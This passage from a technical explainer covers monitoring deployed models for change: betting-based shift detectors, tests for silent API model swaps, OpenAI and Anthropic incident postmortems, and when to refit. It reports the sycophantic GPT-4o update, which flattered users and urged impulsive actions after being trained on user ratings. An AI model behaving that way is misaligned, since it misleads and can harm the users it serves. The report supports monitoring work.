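The pass rate on live traffic can fall even if the model stays the same. Suppose 80% of requests are coding questions, which the model passes 95% of the time, and 20% are questions about long documents, which it passes 70% of the time. The overall pass rate is 90%. If the share of questions about long documents rises to 32%, the overall rate falls to 87%. The pass rate on the fixed prompts would still be 90%, because their mix does not change when users' requests do.

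If wₖ is the share of requests of kind k, qₖ is the pass rate for that kind, and a prime marks the values after the change, then

Change in pass rate = Σ (w′ₖ − wₖ) qₖ + Σ w′ₖ (q′ₖ − qₖ)

The first sum is the effect of different requests, and the second is the effect of different performance on the same kinds of request. This split depends on how well the list of kinds separates the requests. If users start asking about longer documents than before, and the list doesn't account for length, the second sum falls too, although the model is the same.

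Running the old and new versions of the model on the same prompts avoids this difficulty. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turn the comparison into a bet like those in the section on scarce labels. If b and b′ are the scores of the two versions' answers, for instance for toxicity, the bettor's wealth changes by a factor of

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

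where a small neural network learns the function φ from earlier prompts, and ε sets how much change the operator will tolerate. They removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning and saved ten stages of each. For one of these models, Llama 3 8B, the test caught even the stages closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using at most 2,000 prompts. False alarms stayed below 5%. The operator needs continued access to the old version, which customers of a commercial provider often don't have.

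To find out how users have changed, the operator has to search for features that nobody listed beforehand. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor propose features as it goes:

1. Before each new text X, the monitor uses earlier texts to choose a score f that it expects to have risen. A language model can suggest one, such as whether a text mentions a particular drug.
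2. The return r is f(X) minus the average of f over a fixed set of reference texts.
3. The bet multiplies the monitor's stake by 1 + λr, where λ is the size of the bet. As in WATCH, the Shiryaev–Roberts rule then decides when to raise an alarm.

Suppose 10% of reference texts mention the drug and λ is 0.5. Each new text that mentions the drug multiplies the stake on this feature by 1.45, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.95. If the share of texts mentioning the drug rises to 60%, the stake grows a thousandfold in about 34 texts, not counting the extra time it takes to find the feature.

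The monitor can change its bets as often as needed because it places each one before receiving the next text. The false-alarm guarantee strictly holds only as the reference set becomes very large, but 30 reference texts were enough in the experiments. On three real datasets, including one from an AI scribe in clinical use, adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm rate. Features suggested by a language model worked best when the change was easy to describe.

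### Silent changes behind an interface

Many businesses use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the provider. The provider can replace or modify the model without telling them, and running a full set of tests often enough to notice a change is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a public project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

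Their own test sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the model's log probabilities for the most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test averages them over several requests and compares the averages from two periods. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods.

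Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one provider) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of which has been confirmed. Two providers didn't reply to questions about the changes, and two others declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only a model's answers, because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on a large marketplace returned token probabilities. The test looks for prompts on which two first tokens are practically tied, so that the model switches between them even at the setting that should always pick the likeliest token. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of the two answers. If both answers are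 still equally likely, three requests with the same prompt all return the same answer a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all of five such prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000.

This test found 8 lasting changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. That is a rate of 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the earlier study. The rate could be higher because the newer study used cheap endpoints, which may change more often, or because some of its alarms were false.

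These tests do not show whether a change made the model better or worse. A sensible use is to run the smaller test every hour and, only if it raises an alarm, run a larger set of graded prompts.

### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies that run the models themselves have much more data but have still missed serious problems. In the incidents below, the companies changed their own systems, so the cases are better evidence about how long detection takes than about changing environments.

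OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's test results generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. Usage data, internal signals and user feedback made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

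The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added these ratings to the training rewards, which OpenAI believes probably contributed to the sycophancy. A change-point detector that monitored the ratings for a decline might well have missed it, because a more flattering model can get better ratings.

Anthropic's failure in August and September 2025 took longer to find. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three bugs in the systems that serve Claude models. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August, one of which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A routine change on 29 August then sent many more requests to the wrong servers, reaching 16% of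 Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2025), explains that its tests did not detect the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. On its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping to identify the bugs. Complaints had jumped on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

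The 200-prompt example shows why small faults like the first are hard to detect. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would have lowered a 90% pass rate by only 0.7 points, a drop that takes about 200 days to detect. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, detection would have taken about 50 days if misrouting had spoiled a tenth of the affected answers that would otherwise have passed. Before August, it had made no difference to users which server handled a request. Logging the server would have let engineers compare servers directly.

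In a similar episode in 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, which the table lists alongside the earlier incidents.

| Change | Began | Fix or rollback | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
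| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Wrong characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler bug, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September | About 10 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

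These times include diagnosis and repair as well as detection. The longest also includes time spent making a decision, because Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning on purpose, and users complained soon afterwards.

The closest example of a feature suddenly starting to matter is a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn as well, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The agent's performance now depended on whether the session had been idle, which a test that always starts a new session could not show. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce.

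The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. As with the other two changes, users' reports had prompted the investigation.

### Agents that depend on each other

Unlike chatbots, agents that learn from rewards have a reward signal that can be monitored. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) tests whether the rewards alone reveal a change. In the paper's game, a speaker sees the colour of the goal and sends a message to a listener, which has to move to the landmark of that colour. The two agents share a reward and work out their own code for the colours.

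Halfway through training, after 20,000 rounds, the experimenters either moved the reward to the landmark farthest from the original goal or replaced red, green and blue with cyan, magenta and yellow. The new colours break the agents' code because the speaker has never had to describe them, though the change may look cosmetic.

The three detectors compared the latest rewards with slightly older ones. One used the raw total for each round, another used a moving average over eight rounds, and the third, called PPR, used a measure of how sharply that average was changing. The delays and early alarms below are averages over three runs, except the delays for raw rewards, which come from the only run in which that detector detected the change.

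| Signal | Delay, new reward | Early alarms | Delay, new colours | Early alarms | Runs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 18,424 rounds | 0 | 4,178 rounds | 0.3 | 1 of 3 for each change |
| Moving average | 104 rounds | 298 | 52 rounds | 300 | All |
| PPR | 251 rounds | 11 | 262 rounds | 8 | All |

The moving average raised an alarm about every 67 rounds before the change, so its delays of 52 and 104 rounds, the shortest of any method, are no evidence that it detected the change. PPR raised an early alarm only about every 2,000 rounds, so its delays of around 250 rounds are unlikely to be luck. Some of the early alarms may have been justified, since the agents were still learning and their rewards were already changing.

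However, PPR's results are sensitive to its settings, which Saberi Khomami and Vassileva chose after comparing several on the colour-change runs. On those runs, averaging over ten rounds instead of eight raised the detection delay from 262 rounds to 1,100, and with another setting PPR missed the change in all three runs.

The new colours reduced the agents' rewards only slightly, much as the CoinRun agent still often reached the coin after the experimenters moved it. A monitor on the colours would have detected cyan in the first round it appeared. But it would have missed the new reward rule, because the agents still saw the same colours and positions.

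## Diagnosing an alarm and updating the model

When a detector raises an alarm, the operator knows that something has probably changed, but not what changed, when, or whether the model needs an update. A sensible order of work is:

1. Check the data collection for faults.
2. Limit the model's use if it could do serious harm in the meantime.
3. Estimate when the change began.
4. Find the feature responsible.
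5. Decide whether to refit the model, and on which data.

The operator should check for data faults first, because refitting a model to faulty data makes matters worse. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital. When they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving a different population, its accuracy fell by 6.1%. Their analysis flagged the number of emergency visits for changes in both its distribution and its relation to the outcome. That combination can mean that the definition of a variable has changed, and the two hospitals had extracted the visits differently. After the researchers corrected this, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup. They found the fault only while searching for the feature responsible,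 so the operator should check the data again whenever the search points to a particular feature.

How far the operator should limit the model's use depends on how much they know. The worst plausible failure of the insurer's claims model costs $9,000 a day, but all of that harm falls on 1% of claims, or about ten a day. If the alarm came from that subgroup, staff can process those ten by hand while the model handles the rest. Either way, the model should keep making predictions in the background for the claims it no longer decides, because the later steps use its errors.

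### When the change began

*Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews the standard way to date a change. The analyst fits the model separately to the cases before and after each possible date, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

This estimate can be far off even when the change itself is beyond doubt. Suppose the mean of the residuals rises by 0.8 standard deviations halfway through 100 cases. All 100 cases help to show that it has risen, and the expected difference between the two halves is four standard errors. But only the cases that lie between two candidate dates help to choose between them. If a candidate is k cases away from the true date and the shift is δ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true date has

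mean = kδ²/2 and standard deviation = δ√k

For k = 10 and δ = 0.8, these are 3.2 and 2.5, so a date that is ten cases off fits better than the true one about 10% of the time. A thousand more cases from long after the change would hardly improve the estimate of the date.

Elliott and Müller (2004), in *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break*, show that the usual 95% confidence intervals for the date are too narrow unless the change is large. They instead test each candidate date τ in turn. The analyst fits one mean before τ and another after it, then checks whether the residuals show signs of a further change. If there was only one change and τ is the right date, there should be none. For a shifted mean, the test statistic is

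U(τ) = [ Σ Sₜ² over t ≤ τ ] / (τ²σ²) + [ Σ Sₜ² over t > τ ] / ((T − τ)²σ²)

where T is the number of cases, σ² the long-run variance, and Sₜ the running total of the residuals, which starts again from zero after τ. The 95% confidence set contains every date for which U is below 0.745. The table gives their simulation results for 100 cases with a change in the middle.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting the change | Usual interval: contains true date | Usual interval: average length | Elliott–Müller set: contains true date | Elliott–Müller set: average length |
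|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 43% | 70% | 53.5 | 95% | 77.7 |
| 0.8 | 95% | 89% | 32.1 | 95% | 42.4 |
| 1.2 | 100% | 94% | 16.0 | 95% | 22.1 |
| 1.6 | 100% | 96% | 9.5 | 95% | 15.1 |

With a shift of 0.8, the test nearly always detects the change, but the confidence set for its date includes 42 of the 100 dates. In practice, according to Casini and Perron, these sets can cover the whole sample even after a very large change, for example when errors are correlated. An empty set suggests that there was more than one change.

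The last time a CUSUM was at zero is likewise only a best guess at when the change began, so the operator should list every software release, new data source and policy change from the whole period in which it could plausibly have begun. To find the feature, it is safer to leave that period out and compare cases from before it with cases from after it.

### Changed inputs or a changed relation

Comparing WATCH's input detector with its main detector, which monitors the model's errors after reweighting for changed inputs, gives a first diagnosis. Prinster and colleagues illustrate the possible results with a sepsis model that uses only the patient's age:

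| Input detector | Main detector | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift | More young adults, a group the training data cover well |
| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift | Much older patients than in the training data |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift | A new microbe that is especially severe in children |

When they created each kind of shift in the medical expenditure data, the detectors showed the expected pattern on average over 200 runs.

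However, the diagnosis covers only the recorded inputs. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses the term "latent concept drift" for drift from variables the model cannot observe. Such a variable often affects both the inputs and the outcome, and *When Shift Happens* (2025) points out that covariate shift and concept shift can then occur together.

Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have a fever, and 30% of those have bacterial sepsis. A new virus then doubles the share of patients with a fever to 40% but causes no bacterial sepsis, so only 15% of feverish patients now have sepsis. If the hospital doesn't record the virus, both detectors should eventually raise an alarm, and the table gives the diagnosis "extreme covariate shift". An operator who accepted this diagnosis might add new fever cases to the training data and keep the old ones, although the old ones now overstate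 the risk of sepsis in feverish patients.

One check is whether the new inputs fall outside the range of the old data. Here they don't, because a fifth of the earlier patients had a fever. Reweighting should therefore have worked, and its failure suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed and that an unrecorded feature may be involved. Soon after a change, an input detector may need more cases before it raises an alarm, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the inputs haven't changed.

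### Finding the feature and confirming it

Suppose the operator tests 200 logged features against the model's errors, and none of them is related to the errors. About ten will be significant at the 5% level, and the largest t-statistic will typically be about 2.9. In new data, that feature has only a 5% chance of being significant again. The operator should therefore search in one part of the data and test only the best candidate in the other. If errors cluster in time, the operator should assign whole days to one part or the other, so that a single cluster cannot produce both the finding and its confirmation.

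Singh and colleagues apply this idea to subgroups in a method called SHIFT:

1. In the first part of the data, fit one model of the expected loss before the change and another of the expected loss after it.
2. Form a candidate subgroup from all cases whose predicted loss has risen by more than a set tolerance.
3. In the second part, test whether the subgroup's loss has really risen by more than that.
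4. If so, test for each feature whether a change involving that feature alone could explain the rise, and keep every feature that the test cannot rule out.

These steps are for a changed relation, and finding the subgroup is more complicated when the inputs have changed. Because of the last step, a feature can stay on the list for lack of evidence against it, so a small dataset may produce a long list. The method can also miss the change. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each period, it detected a changed relation in one subgroup 56% of the time, while two general-purpose tests detected it 26% and 6% of the time.

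Knowing which subgroup and feature are affected allows a smaller update to the model. Singh and colleagues took a model that predicted public health insurance coverage in Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana, where its AUC was 0.692. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUC to 0.730. Updating it only for the subgroup and demographic features that SHIFT had flagged raised it to 0.748, though the confidence intervals overlap. In one subgroup, full retraining scored 0.418 and the targeted update scored 0.664, but the researchers had picked that subgroup because full retraining did badly there, so the comparison favours the targeted update.

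### Refitting on old data, new data or both

There are few new cases at first, so a model fitted to them alone is noisy. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that adding old cases can improve forecasts even though it biases the model.

Suppose the delivery firm forecasts the time for one route by its average, and single deliveries vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The true average then rises by δ minutes. The firm has 900 deliveries from before the change and 25 from after it. An average of all 925 misses 900/925 of the shift, so its expected squared error is

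(0.973δ)² + 100/925

The average of the 25 new deliveries has no bias, but its variance is 100/25 = 4.

| Shift | Squared bias, all cases | Variance, all cases | Total, all cases | Total, new cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.95 | 0.11 | 1.06 | 4.00 |
| 2 minutes | 3.79 | 0.11 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| 3 minutes | 8.52 | 0.11 | 8.63 | 4.00 |
| 5 minutes | 23.67 | 0.11 | 23.78 | 4.00 |

With n₁ old cases, n₂ new cases and a standard deviation of σ, using only the new cases is better if

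|δ| > σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the old and new averages. It is 2.03 minutes here and falls to 1.05 once the firm has 100 new deliveries, so a shift that is too small to act on this week may justify refitting next month.

A weighted mixture of the two averages can do better than either one. *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) shows that the best weight on the average of all cases is 1/(1 + ζ), where ζ is the square of the shift measured in these standard errors. For a shift of 3 minutes, the weight is 31% and the expected squared error falls to 2.8. The firm has to estimate both the shift and its date. Boot and Pick find that a mixture based on estimates still beats the average of new cases in nearly all situations, but does worse than the average of all cases when the shift is small.

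Pesaran and Timmermann conclude that old cases help most when the shift is small, there are few new cases, or the data become noisier at the change. They also describe a way to choose which data to use without estimating when the change happened. The analyst sets aside the most recent cases, forecasts them with models fitted to data from different starting points, and keeps the starting point with the smallest error. In their simulations they set aside a quarter of the sample. Soon after an alarm this would be a mistake, because a quarter of the firm's 925 deliveries is 231, and only 25 of those are new.

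No method was best in all the simulations. Estimating the date of the change first tended to work better for large shifts, while averaging forecasts over many starting points, without estimating a date, worked better for some small ones. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* shows that, for models that forecast a series from its own past, the best choice also depends on the direction of the change.

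### When to ignore a real change

An ordinary break test can show that a shift is not zero, but the firm needs to know whether the shift is large enough for the new cases alone to give better forecasts than all the cases together. Boot and Pick designed a test for this. If the date of the shift is known, the two forecasts are equally accurate when the shift is one standard error. The firm can conclude at the 5% level that the new cases alone are better only if the squared t-statistic exceeds 7.00, compared with 3.84 in an ordinary test. A t-statistic of 2.3 is therefore good evidence of a change but does not justify discarding the old data.

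If the date of the change is unknown, the shift must be even larger, because the operator may discard useful new cases or keep misleading old ones. The two forecasts then perform equally well when the shift is 1.2 standard errors for a change 85% of the way through the sample, or 3.0 standard errors for a change 15% of the way through.

The result of the test also depends on the features of the case being forecast. If closed depots now cause twice the delay but every depot will be open tomorrow, the forecasts for tomorrow don't need correcting.

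Boot and Pick applied their test to 130 monthly US economic series, using ten years of data at a time. With a model that used one past month, Andrews's test found a break in 21.9% of these samples, while theirs found one that mattered for forecasting in 10.2%. With a model that used six past months, the shares were 11.4% and 3.7%. Where at least one of the tests found a break, following theirs instead of Andrews's reduced the average squared forecast error by 5% with the one-month model and 7% with the six-month model.

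All these results concern average squared error, which can be a poor measure when rare errors are very harmful. Suppose the firm delivers urgent medicines, and a delivery more than 25 minutes later than forecast does serious harm. If deliveries become 2 minutes slower, the average of all cases and the average of the 25 new ones have almost the same expected squared error as forecasts. But if delivery times are normally distributed, 1.06% of deliveries are dangerously late when the firm uses the average of all cases, compared with 0.71% when it uses the average of the new ones. If deliveries had become 2 minutes faster instead, the average of all cases would have been safer, with 0.35% dangerously late.

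Pesaran and Timmermann note that their methods also work with other measures of loss, so the firm could choose its data to minimise the cost of late deliveries. However, 25 new deliveries will probably include no dangerous delays, so the firm would have to estimate the risk from the whole spread of errors, as in this example, or allow extra time until it has more data.

### Restarting the detector

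A refitted model has its own normal error rate, so the old baseline no longer applies. The operator should estimate the new rate from recent cases held back from the refitting, and also update the thresholds and any reference attributions. A reliable baseline may require a thousand cases or more. Until then, a fixed limit on the error rate can at least detect a gross failure.

The detector's score also has to start again. In the version of WATCH that controls the average run length, Prinster and colleagues restart the sum after each alarm and consider only changes that began since then. A lifetime guarantee has to cover all the runs together, because ten runs that each have a 1% chance of a false alarm could have a combined chance of almost 10%. To keep the total at 1%, the operator can allow 0.5% for the first run, 0.25% for the second and so on, which means raising the alarm at a wealth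 of 200, then 400, then 800. Each new run is then a little slower to detect a change.

After a false alarm, the operator can reset the score and keep the baseline. A real change that the operator has decided to ignore is harder to handle, because the detector will keep raising alarms about it unless the operator updates the baseline. But repeated updates can let small changes add up unnoticed. Five ignored shifts of 2 minutes in the same direction, for example, would make the firm's forecasts wrong by 10 minutes. The operator should therefore update the baseline but also keep the original, and limit how far performance may fall below it in total.
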